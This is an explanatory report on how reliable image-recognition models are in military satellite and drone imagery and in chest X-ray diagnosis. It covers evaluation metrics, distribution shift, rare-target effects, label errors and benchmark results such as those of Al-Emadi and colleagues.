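# Reliability of image-recognition AI in defence and chest radiography

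## How image models are scored, and what changes between test and use

Image-recognition AI identifies what a picture shows. Armed forces use it to search satellite and drone imagery for vehicles, ships and buildings, and hospitals use it to look for signs of disease on chest X-rays. Most current systems are neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by feeding the program examples instead of writing rules. An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". An object detector draws a rectangular box around each object it finds and gives it a label and a confidence between 0 and 1.

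Developers usually build and score both kinds of model on a benchmark, a fixed public dataset with correct answers and a scoring rule. The images from a mission or clinic, called operational data, are different, and a model's accuracy on them can be much lower than its benchmark score. Any difference between the two sets of images is called distribution shift.

### Training and the held-out test

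Training starts from n images x₁ … xₙ, each with a label yᵢ that a person or a medical record has supplied. The network h turns an image into a prediction, and a loss function ℓ measures how far that prediction lies from the label. For a classifier the loss is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability; for a detector it also grows as the box drifts from the true position. The training procedure then adjusts the network's numbers, θ, in many small steps to reduce the average loss:

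L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A large network can memorise its training images, so its score on them is a poor measure of how well it will perform on new ones. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the usual remedy of splitting the labelled data into three parts. Developers use the training set to fit the network's parameters, check its performance on a validation set during training to detect memorisation, and hold back a test set until the end. In practice, teams reuse the same test set over many rounds of development, and information about it influences their design choices. Castro and colleagues warn that the reported score then becomes unrealistic.

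If the images in an untouched test set are independent random draws from some distribution P, the model's average score on them approaches its expected score under P as the test set grows. This does not establish how well the model will perform on any other distribution. Randomly splitting one dataset guarantees that training and test images share the same P, meaning the same cameras, hospitals, years and annotators. In *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) identify a shared distribution as the founding assumption of training by average loss, and they judge that it rarely holds in the real world. Castro and colleagues note that performance can be arbitrarily poor if there is no limit on how far the new data may differ. Operational images also arrive without correct answers, so a fall in accuracy can go unnoticed unless another signal, such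 as the model's own confidence, gives a warning.

### Scores for whole images

A classifier gives each image a score s. Somebody chooses a decision threshold t, and the system raises an alarm when s is above t. Every image then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP, targets found), false negatives (FN, targets missed), false positives (FP, false alarms) and true negatives (TN, target-free images with no alarm).

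Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of real targets or cases that the model finds. Specificity is the share of target-free images that the model leaves unflagged. Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of alarms that are correct. Lowering the threshold for raising an alarm increases recall but lowers specificity, so neither is very informative without the other.

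To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one:

AUC = P(s(X⁺) > s(X⁻))

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, two models with the same AUC can perform quite differently at the threshold a hospital uses.

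Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. A calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so that among all images with a score of 0.8, 80% contain the target:

P(Y = 1 | s(X) = p) = p, for every p

The common way of measuring departures from this is to sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its share of the images:

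Expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a set of recommendations from a large group of imaging specialists, cautions against reading too much into a good calibration result. A classifier that answers 0.5 for every image is perfectly calibrated on a dataset where half the images are positive, but it is useless because it cannot distinguish positive images from negative ones. A calibrated score of 0.8 therefore means that about 80% of the images given that score are positive, and it should not be read as an individual patient's risk.

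### Scores for detectors

With a detector, the scorer must first decide whether a predicted box counts as a hit. The usual rule is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box A and the true box B share, divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

A predicted box is commonly required to have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with the true box. The same position error lowers the IoU much more for small objects. If the true box is 100 pixels square and a predicted box of the same size sits 2 pixels too far right and 2 too low, the IoU is 0.92. With boxes 10 pixels square, roughly the size of a car in many satellite images, the same error gives an IoU of 0.47, and the detection fails. Each true object can match only one prediction, so a second box on the same truck normally counts as a false alarm.

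Detection has no true negatives, since nobody can count the places where a model rightly drew no box. Specificity and the ordinary AUC are therefore undefined for boxes, so the field uses precision and recall. Lowering the confidence threshold one detection at a time gives a series of precision and recall pairs, which average precision (AP) condenses into one number. Suppose a test set holds four vehicles and a detector returns five boxes which, from most to least confident, are a hit, a hit, a false alarm, a hit and a false alarm. Precision is 1 after the second hit, at a recall of 0.5, and 0.75 after the third, at a recall of 0.75. The detector never finds the fourth vehicle, so precision counts as zero at any higher recall. The standard procedure, which *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) sets out step by step, takes the highest precision achieved at or above each of 101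 recall levels (0, 0.01, … 1) and averages these values, giving about 0.69 in this example.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all object classes. COCO, a public dataset of everyday photographs with 80 object categories, popularised a stricter version that repeats the calculation at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and averages the results. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate models that work with images, describes this version as the community's common measure of progress. The name can also refer to a different formula. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) traced this use to a well-known 2018 contest in finding cells, whose formula influential later papers copied.

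mAP has two weaknesses in operational use. It combines results from every threshold, but an analyst works at one, so it does not show how many false alarms to expect per image or per square kilometre. Also, as Maier-Hein and colleagues point out, adding images with no objects and no predictions does not change AP. A benchmark made mostly of scenes that contain targets may therefore not test how a detector behaves over a thousand square kilometres without any. Medical researchers often prefer to plot recall against the number of false alarms per image, which does take account of empty images. Others reduce a detector's boxes to a single score for each image and compute an ordinary AUC across all the images, but Reinke and colleagues show that a confident box in the wrong part of a diseased image then counts as a success.

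### Three ways the data can change

Think of images and labels as random draws from a joint distribution P(X, Y), the probability of meeting image X together with correct label Y. Elementary probability splits it in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

The joint distribution of images and labels can be factored in two ways. In the first, an image appears and a rule then determines its label. In the second, the target is either present or absent, and the image depends on which. If the joint distribution in use differs from the one in training, at least one factor in each version must have changed, and the kind of change determines which remedy will help.

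Input shift, or covariate shift, means that P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking datasets, gives the example of a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime images and then used in heavy fog. Fog doesn't change the correct label for a truck, but the model makes errors because it had too few foggy images to learn from. In hospitals the usual causes are new scanners, new imaging protocols and different patients, according to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays, contains images from two makes of scanner in a ratio of about 60 to 40. A model trained on PadChest would face a different P(X) at a hospital that owned only the less common make, even if the patients were identical.

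Prevalence shift, or label shift, means that P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Targets look as they always did, but there are more or fewer of them. DataEval's example is a model that learned from equal numbers of target and non-target images and now works where targets are rare. A hospital meets the same thing when pneumonia becomes less common in summer, or when a model moves from a specialist ward to a general practice. Bayes' rule gives the consequence for the model's scores. If π is the prevalence, the odds that an image contains the target change by a fixed factor:

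new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

A model calibrated on a dataset in which half the images contain the target might give an image a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If the model is then used where only one image in a thousand contains the target, the correct odds for that same image are 4 to 999, a probability of 0.4%. The model's score of 0.8 is therefore too high by a factor of 200.

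Concept shift means that P(Y | X) changes, so the same image now has a different correct label. In defence, DataEval gives the example of a new vehicle variant that resembles an existing class but belongs in another. In medicine, Castro and colleagues describe a project whose health centres use slightly different annotation policies or grading scales, or where trainees label images at one centre and senior radiologists at another. When only the labelling changes, the images look the same, so inspecting them does not reveal the shift. Castro and colleagues see no clear technical fix without knowing how the labelling changed, and they suggest that someone may have to relabel part of the data.

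Real events usually mix the three components. A detector that moves from one theatre to another meets new terrain, a new density of targets and perhaps new vehicle types all at once. It still matters to tell the components apart, because a remedy for one does not carry over to the others. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, note that a light correction of the model's outputs often fixes prevalence shift. The same correction can badly damage calibration when the true cause is a new scanner.

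### When the target is rare

Prevalence shift deserves a full calculation, because it can ruin a system whose recall and specificity have not moved at all. Let a model have a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Its precision depends on the prevalence π:

Precision = (recall × π) / [recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

The table applies the formula to 100,000 images, first in a test set where 10% contain the target and then in use, where 0.1% do.

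| | 10% contain the target | 0.1% contain the target |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the target | 10,000 | 100 |
| Targets found | 9,000 | 90 |
| Targets missed | 1,000 | 10 |
| False alarms | 4,500 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 9,000 / 13,500 = 66.7% | 90 / 5,085 = 1.8% |
| Share of all images judged correctly | 94.5% | 95.0% |

Two in three alarms are correct in the test, but fewer than one in fifty in use. The AUC is the same in both columns because it compares one positive image with one negative image, so it doesn't depend on how many of each there are. Plain accuracy, in the bottom row, rises slightly in use, although a program that never raised an alarm would score higher still, at 99.9%.

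If the images are tiles from a wide-area satellite search, each 500 metres on a side, the 100,000 tiles cover 25,000 square kilometres, and 100 of them contain a missile launcher. Analysts must open 5,085 tiles to find 90 launchers, and the other ten are in tiles that nobody opens. In a screening clinic, the same figures mean that 5,085 people are called back for further tests, 4,995 of whom do not have the disease, and ten people who do have it are wrongly reassured.

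Whether either system is worth using depends on how harmful its errors are. The model raises about 55 false alarms for each target it finds, so using it is better than not looking only if missing a target is more than about 55 times as bad as a false alarm. An intelligence staff might readily accept that ratio, since checking a tile takes seconds and the alternative is to open all 100,000. The clinic's false alarms fall on healthy people, who may face a scan or a biopsy. Maier-Hein and colleagues imagine a physician who would accept ten unnecessary biopsies to find one more cancer, and the model fails by that standard. For half its alarms to be right at a prevalence of 0.1%, with recall still at 90%, its specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.91%. That means cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.09%, a reduction by a factor of about 55.

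Maier-Hein and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a classifier finds 10 of 11 positives among about 10,000 images and raises 100 false alarms. The average of its recall and specificity is high, at 0.95, but its precision is only 0.09. In their simulation of a rare disease, a model with an AUC of 0.95 had an average precision of only 0.32.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured these effects on real images. They trained networks on 30 public medical tasks, including X-ray, endoscopy and microscopy, and tuned them on class-balanced data. They then resampled separate test images so that the ratio of the most common class to the rarest ranged from 1 to 10. Calibration worsened as the imbalance grew, and the thresholds that were best on the development data were no longer best. Without recalibration, the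 F1 score, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1, differed from its development value by as much as 0.46. The AUC did not change, as expected in theory. The ratio in the satellite search is a thousand to one, so the problem is probably worse for rare targets than these figures show.

Godau and colleagues corrected for changes in prevalence by re-weighting the calibration step with an estimate of the new prevalence. This needs no new labelled images, and it kept miscalibration close to zero over the range they tested. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration. Three years later, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), the report of a contest in detecting early oesophageal cancer, still describes prevalence shift as insufficiently handled by common development practice.

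Recalibration reveals the 1.8% and helps in choosing a better threshold, but it does not change the model's ability to rank images. The calculation also assumes that recall and specificity stay the same between test and use, which is true only if P(X | Y) is constant. Target-free tiles from open desert may be easier to classify than those in a benchmark, and tiles from a scrapyard may be much harder. People who attend screening tend to have earlier and fainter disease than hospital inpatients, which lowers recall.

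### Wrong labels and hidden subgroups

The discussion so far has assumed that the labels are correct. Public datasets are large because their makers found a way to label them that takes little work, but it introduces errors. PadChest's disease labels, for example, derive from the text of radiology reports. Castro and colleagues observe that a radiologist writing such a report may rely on blood tests or other results, so the label can record something the image does not show. Reports also sometimes omit a visible finding that did not matter to the doctor who requested the X-ray. Because of such doubts, expert radiologists relabelled part of a large chest X-ray collection from the US National Institutes of Health by hand, looking for pneumonia-like opacities. In overhead imagery, annotators draw boxes around objects a few pixels wide and can miss some or confuse similar types.

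Random label errors make a good model look worse, especially when targets are rare. Suppose 10% of 10,000 test images contain a target and 5% of all labels are wrong. The dataset then lists 1,400 images as positive, of which 950 contain a target and 450 don't. A flawless model would flag only those 950 of the 1,400, so its measured recall would be 68%.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because they raise the score. If the same labelling method produced both the training and the test labels, a model can learn the method's mistakes and score well by repeating them. Castro and colleagues make this point about hand-drawn tumour outlines, where the model learns to replicate a particular annotation process instead of the true anatomy. Testing on held-out images from the same dataset cannot reveal the problem. The way images are selected can also distort a dataset. Doctors biopsy only skin lesions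 that look suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy-proven labels leaves out the ordinary lesions that a clinic mostly sees. Choosing images partly by appearance and partly by diagnosis, as the makers of curated benchmarks often do, can even create associations that do not exist in the population. These associations are one source of the shortcuts that models learn from X-rays.

An average can also be accurate and still conceal a failure. The overall score is a weighted sum over subgroups g, where w_g is each group's share of the test images:

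overall score = Σ w_g · score_g

If a model is right on 95% of ordinary images but only 40% of a group that makes up one image in twenty, its overall accuracy is still about 92%. Researchers call this hidden stratification when nobody has recorded which images belong to the group, which might be vehicles under camouflage nets or patients who had to be X-rayed lying down.

When a dataset records which group each image belongs to, the effect of the groups can be measured. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles datasets with natural shifts between training and test data. In one of them, models classify satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards, and the official score is accuracy in whichever of five world regions the model does worst. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues,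 2021) reports that this region is generally Africa. Africa has few training images, but Oceania has even fewer, so a shortage of images cannot fully explain the low accuracy.

Recent work still finds a gap between test and use. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), a standard model classified 68.6% of images correctly when they came from the same years as its training data, but only 40.2% in the worst region in later years. The best method in that comparison reached 69.2% and 42.8%. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026) reports that a similar model scored 57.3% across all regions in the later years and 39.4% in the worst one. About eleven points of the drop are therefore associated with the later years, and another eighteen with measuring the worst region instead of the average. *Proposal2Adapter* also lists a rival method that adapts the network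 using a few unlabelled images from the new setting. Its overall accuracy is 57.6%, almost the same as the standard model's, but its worst-region accuracy is 52.3%, so comparing only overall accuracy would miss the difference.

Worst-group scores can also be unreliable when a group has few test images. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) gives the example of the wildlife-camera dataset in the same collection, where a few camera sites have only a handful of test images and a single mistake can decide the worst-site score. The paper therefore includes only sites with at least 50 images in its group average. This makes the score more stable but leaves out the rarest conditions, which can be included only by collecting enough test images of each.

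## Satellite imagery: detectors tested on new climates and disasters

Satellite images are well suited to measuring distribution shift because most have a place and a date, so researchers can train a detector on one region or period and test it on another. They usually use public datasets that others built for different purposes, and those purposes affect what the scores mean.

### Four public datasets

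US defence or intelligence bodies funded or helped to build three of the most widely used datasets. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes a general-purpose dataset for finding objects from above. It came from the Pentagon's technology office DIUx, the satellite company DigitalGlobe and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which later took over much of Project Maven, the US military's image-recognition programme. *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019) paired images from before and after natural disasters so that relief agencies could map damaged buildings automatically. The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded *Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017), a dataset for recognising what buildings and land are used for. DOTA, by contrast, is an academic benchmark, described in *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues,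 2021). It covers objects that can point in any direction, so its boxes are rotated to fit.

| Dataset | Images and resolution | Labels | Coverage | Labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xView | WorldView-3 satellite, 0.3 m per pixel | About 1 million boxes in 60 classes | Over 1,400 km² on several continents | Trained crowd workers at one facility |
| xBD | Maxar satellites, about 0.3–0.8 m | 850,736 building outlines, four damage levels | 19 disasters, 2011–2019 | Annotators, with experts checking samples |
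| DOTA v2.0 | Google Earth, two Chinese satellites, aircraft over Rotterdam; 0.1–4.5 m | 1,793,658 boxes in 18 classes | Sites worldwide, locations not supplied | Volunteers, mainly from Wuhan University |
| Functional Map of the World | Four DigitalGlobe satellites, nominally 0.5 m | Over 1 million images in 62 categories | 207 countries and territories | 642 online crowd workers |

The makers of these datasets chose most of the scenes because they contained something to label. For xView, they took the coordinates of mines, ports and airfields from public databases and kept a place only if a manual search confirmed that it contained the relevant objects. In DOTA, labelled objects fill 3.7% of the area of the Google Earth images, but only 0.3% of the full-size scenes from the Gaofen-2 and Jilin-1 satellites, which Ding and colleagues consider close to real applications. A detector's precision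 on images like those from Google Earth is therefore a poor guide to its precision on full-size scenes.

The labels also have weaknesses. A batch of xView labels passed inspection if it reached a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.95 against expert labels, so up to a quarter of the boxes in a passing batch might match nothing the experts drew. Experts who checked a sample of xBD's damage labels found only 2–3% wrong and corrected them. A bigger problem is how xBD defines damage. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that the scale defines flood damage by a building's surroundings, so water around a house counts as minor damage whatever the state of its walls. A model can therefore score well on these labels by recognising floodwater.

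The standard tests for xView and xBD don't measure performance in new places. Lam and colleagues split xView by image rather than by region. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) reports that xBD's standard test images come from disasters that are also in the training set.

### Regrouping the images by climate and disaster

In *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2025, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli regrouped the xView and xBD datasets to test detectors on new climates and disasters. They call the result Real-World Distribution Shifts. For the climate test, they used each xView image's coordinates to find its zone in the Köppen classification, and kept the tropical, dry and temperate zones. The zones did not contain the same objects, so they kept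 only the 16 classes with enough examples in all three.

The other two tests use xBD. One compares floods in India with floods in the United States, and the other compares four hurricanes (Florence, Michael, Harvey and Matthew). The team turned the building outlines into boxes. They also merged the four damage levels into "damaged" and "no damage", because some levels had too few examples. They then divided the images from each zone, country or hurricane into training, validation and test sets.

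They compared six detectors. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN are older designs that propose regions and then classify them, while TOOD and DINO are more recent. Grounding DINO and GLIP build on large models trained with images and text, which lets them search for objects described in words. The team trained each detector on one group of images at a time, using the detector's default settings. They scored it with the strict COCO version of mAP, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

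In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the score of a detector trained on the same zone, country or hurricane as the test images. The second is the average score when the same design learned from one of the others. The percentage is the relative drop:

drop = 100 × (mAP_familiar − mAP_unfamiliar) / mAP_familiar

| Detector | Tropical | Dry | Temperate | India floods | US floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
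| Faster R-CNN | 7.2 → 3.9 (47%) | 7.5 → 6.0 (20%) | 7.7 → 3.4 (56%) | 4.5 → 1.3 (71%) | 25.5 → 1.8 (93%) |
| Mask R-CNN | 7.3 → 3.7 (49%) | 7.7 → 5.8 (25%) | 7.8 → 3.5 (55%) | 4.3 → 1.2 (72%) | 25.9 → 2.0 (92%) |
| TOOD | 7.8 → 4.0 (49%) | 7.8 → 6.1 (22%) | 8.2 → 4.0 (52%) | 5.1 → 1.6 (69%) | 27.6 → 2.4 (91%) |
| DINO | 11.0 → 5.6 (49%) | 9.6 → 8.0 (17%) | 11.0 → 5.6 (49%) | 7.0 → 2.2 (69%) | 30.8 → 4.3 (86%) |
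| Grounding DINO | 12.9 → 7.5 (42%) | 10.8 → 10.0 (7%) | 13.1 → 7.1 (46%) | 6.7 → 3.3 (51%) | 31.3 → 10.8 (65%) |
| GLIP | 9.8 → 6.3 (36%) | 8.8 → 8.2 (7%) | 9.2 → 5.4 (41%) | 6.7 → 3.3 (51%) | 30.7 → 11.9 (61%) |

| Detector | Florence | Michael | Harvey | Matthew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 34.5 → 8.6 (75%) | 18.6 → 6.5 (65%) | 25.1 → 3.7 (85%) | 1.5 → 0.3 (78%) |
| Mask R-CNN | 34.0 → 8.3 (76%) | 19.1 → 6.9 (64%) | 25.6 → 3.7 (86%) | 1.7 → 0.4 (78%) |
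| TOOD | 35.7 → 10.4 (71%) | 21.0 → 7.1 (66%) | 27.5 → 4.4 (84%) | 2.4 → 0.5 (78%) |
| DINO | 36.5 → 12.0 (67%) | 20.6 → 7.6 (63%) | 31.4 → 4.9 (84%) | 2.5 → 0.8 (69%) |
| Grounding DINO | 39.3 → 17.4 (56%) | 24.2 → 9.3 (62%) | 31.0 → 7.7 (75%) | 3.3 → 1.2 (65%) |
| GLIP | 40.8 → 19.0 (53%) | 23.9 → 10.2 (57%) | 29.2 → 7.0 (76%) | 3.7 → 1.3 (64%) |

Every detector lost accuracy in every column. Faster R-CNN had the largest drop, 93%, on the US floods, where it scored 25.5 after training on American images and 1.8 after training on Indian ones. Grounding DINO and GLIP had the smallest, 7%, in the dry zone. Scores in the climate test were low even on familiar images, where the best was 13.1, so a small drop there does not mean a detector is good.

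### What the drops measure

Both numbers in a cell refer to the same kind of test image. *WILDS* recommends this because a harder set of test images would otherwise look like an effect of shift. But the amount of training data still varies, with 43,272 labelled training objects in the dry zone, 117,265 in the tropical zone and 124,717 in the temperate zone. A detector from outside the dry zone was therefore trained on nearly three times as many examples as the local one, which may explain why it scored only slightly lower there. In the other two zones, half of the outside score comes from detectors trained on the small dry set, so some of the loss may come from having less training data.

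The disaster tests mix several kinds of shift. Al-Emadi and colleagues describe their subject as input shift, but the proportion of damaged buildings in the training data also varies, from 21% for Florence to 82% for Matthew. The visual meaning of "damaged" may change too, since labels in flooded areas depend on the surrounding water. The 93% figure is therefore an unreliable measure of how much American and Indian landscapes differ, but it is still relevant to a relief agency, which will face all of these changes at once in the next flood. The Matthew scores are too low to support much of a conclusion, and the team suspects that noisy labels and class imbalance are the cause.

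The "familiar" scores may also overstate how well a detector would do on a new town in the same climate zone. Each xView image is a one-kilometre square cut from a larger area, and the procedure for dividing the images into training and test sets ignored their location. Neighbouring squares from the same town could therefore end up in different sets.

The team found that detectors trained on tropical images and tested on dry ones lost performance mainly by misclassifying objects. The next largest cause was false alarms on empty background for Grounding DINO and GLIP, and missed objects for Faster R-CNN. An analyst who only needs to know that a vehicle is present would probably be less affected than one who needs to know its type.

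Training on several zones or hurricanes at once usually helped. With Florence held out, training GLIP on the other three hurricanes together raised its score from 19.0 to 30.7 and reduced its performance drop from 53% to 25%. With Harvey held out, the score rose only from 7.0 to 7.8. More sources also mean more images, so quantity as well as variety may explain the gain. Because the gain varied so much between hurricanes, an agency could not use the average to predict how much this training would help with its next one.

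### Accuracy across years and regions

The satellite task in *WILDS*, built from Functional Map of the World, also tests the effect of time. Its original results are old, but they help to separate the effects of time and place. A standard network trained on images from before 2013 classified 59.7% of new images from those years correctly, and 53.0% of images from 2016 onwards. Accuracy in the worst region fell much further, from 58.3% to 32.3%. On images from 2017, the last year in the test, overall accuracy was 48.1%.

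Africa was the worst region on newer images, but on images from the earlier years the network classified about 69.1% of African scenes correctly, second only to Oceania. The large regional gap appeared only in the newer images. The benchmark paper suggests that African infrastructure may have changed more over the period. It also reports a different mix of categories there, with far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes. A new satellite, WorldView-3, began supplying images in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp fall when it arrived.

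The team then replaced half the training images with labelled images from 2013 to 2018, keeping the total number the same. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, and average accuracy from 53.0% to 57.4%. Three training methods designed to cope with shift did not match this improvement, scoring between 30.0% and 31.7% in the worst region when trained on only the older images.

Later methods have narrowed the gap. *Proposal2Adapter* lists 52.3% for adapting to a few unlabelled images, compared with the 48.6% that the older network reached with thousands of recent labelled ones, although the newer method starts from a different network. Unlabelled images are also much easier to obtain than labelled ones for anyone with access to a satellite.

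### Whether pretraining narrows the gap

Pretraining means training a network on a very large collection of images before adapting it to a particular task. Al-Emadi and colleagues' results offer some support for it. Grounding DINO and GLIP, which were trained broadly on images and text, had smaller percentage drops in performance than the other four detectors in all nine columns. On the US floods, their performance fell by 61–65%, compared with 86–93% for the others. The two also differ from the other detectors in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference, and a 61% drop is still severe.

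Several dozen teams have pretrained networks on satellite images, hoping that one network will serve many regions and sensors. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 16 networks, some pretrained on satellite or aerial images and others on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. They kept each network fixed, trained a small classifier on top of it, and then degraded the test images with effects such as simulated cloud. Across four classification datasets, the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images were no more accurate on clean images than the ImageNet networks, and no more robust to the degradation.

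The satellite-pretrained networks were also more overconfident under simulated cloud. On the two datasets where every network received the same colour images, both groups had an expected calibration error of about 0.02 in clear conditions. At the third grade of cloud severity, it rose to 0.44 for the satellite-pretrained networks and 0.25 for the others. At the highest grade, average accuracy was 15%, yet a rule meant to withhold low-confidence answers let nearly all answers through, so an analyst relying on confidence scores would have had almost no warning of bad predictions. *REOBench* (2025) likewise found that satellite-pretrained models performed noticeably worse when it tested them on six tasks with twelve kinds of image degradation.

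These experiments do not measure the regional gap directly, because cloud over a familiar scene is different from a new region. EarthShift, a 2026 benchmark by Doerksen and Kerner, is better suited to this because it compares performance on paired datasets from different regions, sensors, periods and sources, according to *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026). In the meantime, comparing published scores is risky. Lehmann and colleagues cite an audit of 152 papers on these models, which found 46 cases where papers reported scores more than ten points apart for the same model on the same benchmark. A discrepancy that large could easily hide a regional benefit or create a false one. There is some evidence that broad pretraining reduces the drop, but neither *Beyond Accuracy* nor *REOBench* gives reason to think that satellite images are better pretraining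 material for this purpose.

### What a military user would still need

The four datasets contain few labels for military objects. xView's main groups are aircraft, passenger vehicles, trucks, railway vehicles, engineering vehicles, vessels and buildings. DOTA has planes, ships, helicopters and two sizes of vehicle, but no class for tanks or missile launchers. Functional Map of the World has a "military facility" category, which applies to whole sites. Christie and colleagues trained one model with no images, only information such as location, time, sun angle and bounding-box size. Its F1 score on military facilities was 0.426, compared with 0.509 for a network trained only on images. Much of the apparent skill at recognising such sites could therefore come from a shortcut, which might fail on a new base in an unexpected place.

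Concealed objects are a particular problem because xView's annotators skipped anything less than about 20% visible, so a detection of a truck almost entirely hidden under netting would be scored as a false alarm. Rare objects have few labelled examples. DOTA has over 1.2 million small vehicles but only 893 helicopters. More examples would not always be enough, though. In Lam and colleagues' first experiments, average precision for pickup trucks, which irregular forces often use to carry weapons, was below 1% despite more than a thousand labelled examples.

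All four datasets also consist of images of reflected sunlight, in visible or near-infrared bands. They lack thermal infrared images, which can show warm objects at night, and radar images, which can be taken in darkness and through cloud. Gupta and colleagues report that disaster analysts sometimes have to use lower-resolution radar when haze hides the ground, whereas Christie and colleagues discarded about 30% of their candidate images for being too cloudy. Another public dataset, xView3, has radar images, but *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that it has no corresponding colour images. Researchers therefore cannot use it to compare the two sensors on the same scene.

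The viewing angle also matters, since a satellite often has to point sideways to photograph a place at short notice. Most satellite datasets consist of views from directly overhead, and models trained on them do worse on slanted ones, according to *Training Domain-invariant Object Detector Faster with Feature Replay and Slow Learner* (2021). DOTA includes views tilted by about 45 degrees, but they all come from aircraft over Rotterdam.

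Finally, public images of a likely area of operations may be scarce or old. Functional Map of the World has 18,750 image sequences from the United States, 1,735 from Ukraine, 540 from Iran, 112 from Somalia and 35 from Afghanistan. Its latest images are from 2018, and xBD's are from 2019. DOTA gives no locations, and dates for only 27% of its Google Earth images, so researchers cannot readily regroup it by region or year as Al-Emadi and colleagues did with xView. Before a force could measure how well a detector works in a new area, it would have to collect and label recent images of that area, taken with the sensors and from the angles it intends to use.

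## Drone imagery: weather, sensors and the number of test flights needed

A force that needs recent images of a small area can often get them more easily from a drone than from a satellite, but drone images vary much more. A car takes up about the same number of pixels in every overhead picture from one satellite sensor. In a single flight, a drone can descend from 200 metres to 10 and tilt its camera from the horizon to the ground, and both change how the car looks.

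### Four public drone datasets

The usual benchmarks for drone imagery are VisDrone and UAVDT, two collections of mostly urban traffic scenes. *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes VisDrone, and *The Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Benchmark* (Du, Qi and colleagues, 2018) describes UAVDT. Two smaller datasets cover other sensors and settings. *HIT-UAV* (Suo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) contains thermal images, which record heat instead of reflected light. *SeaDronesSee* (Varga, Kiefer and colleagues, 2021) shows boats and volunteer swimmers in open water.

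| Dataset | Images | Labelled objects | Altitude | Conditions | Training and test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDrone | 10,209 photographs, 263 video clips | Over 2.5 million boxes; people and vehicles in ten classes | Not recorded; roughly 5–200 m | Varied weather and light in 14 Chinese cities | From different locations |
| UAVDT | About 80,000 frames from 100 videos | 841,500 boxes on about 2,700 vehicles | Three bands, from 10 m to over 70 m | Day, night and fog | From different locations |
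| HIT-UAV | 2,898 thermal frames | 24,899 people, cars, bicycles and other objects | 60–130 m | Day and night, no rain | Sampled frames, divided 70/20/10 |
| SeaDronesSee | 5,630 images for detection | Swimmers, boats and life jackets in six classes | 5–260 m | Several days with different light | Different parts of the same videos |

An object's size in the image depends on its distance from the camera:

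width in pixels = focal length in pixels × true width / distance

Doubling the distance to an object cuts its area in the image to a quarter. In UAVDT, a vehicle close to a low-flying drone can fill 22.6% of the frame, while the smallest vehicles seen from above 70 metres fill about 0.005%, or 29 pixels, which is a patch about five pixels square. At that size, a predicted box shifted by one pixel both horizontally and vertically fails the usual IoU test.

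The camera angle changes an object's apparent shape and size. From directly overhead, a person is little more than a dot, and street photographs contain almost no such views. The drone's movement also blurs the image. At 15 metres per second, a drone travels 15 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. If each pixel covers 3 centimetres of ground, every point smears across five pixels.

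Du and colleagues report that R-FCN, a detector of that period, had an average precision of only 34% on the drone images in UAVDT, compared with 70% on the hard images in KITTI, a dataset filmed from a car. In both cases the detector was trained for the dataset it was tested on, so the gap reflects the difficulty of drone images and not a difference between training and test data.
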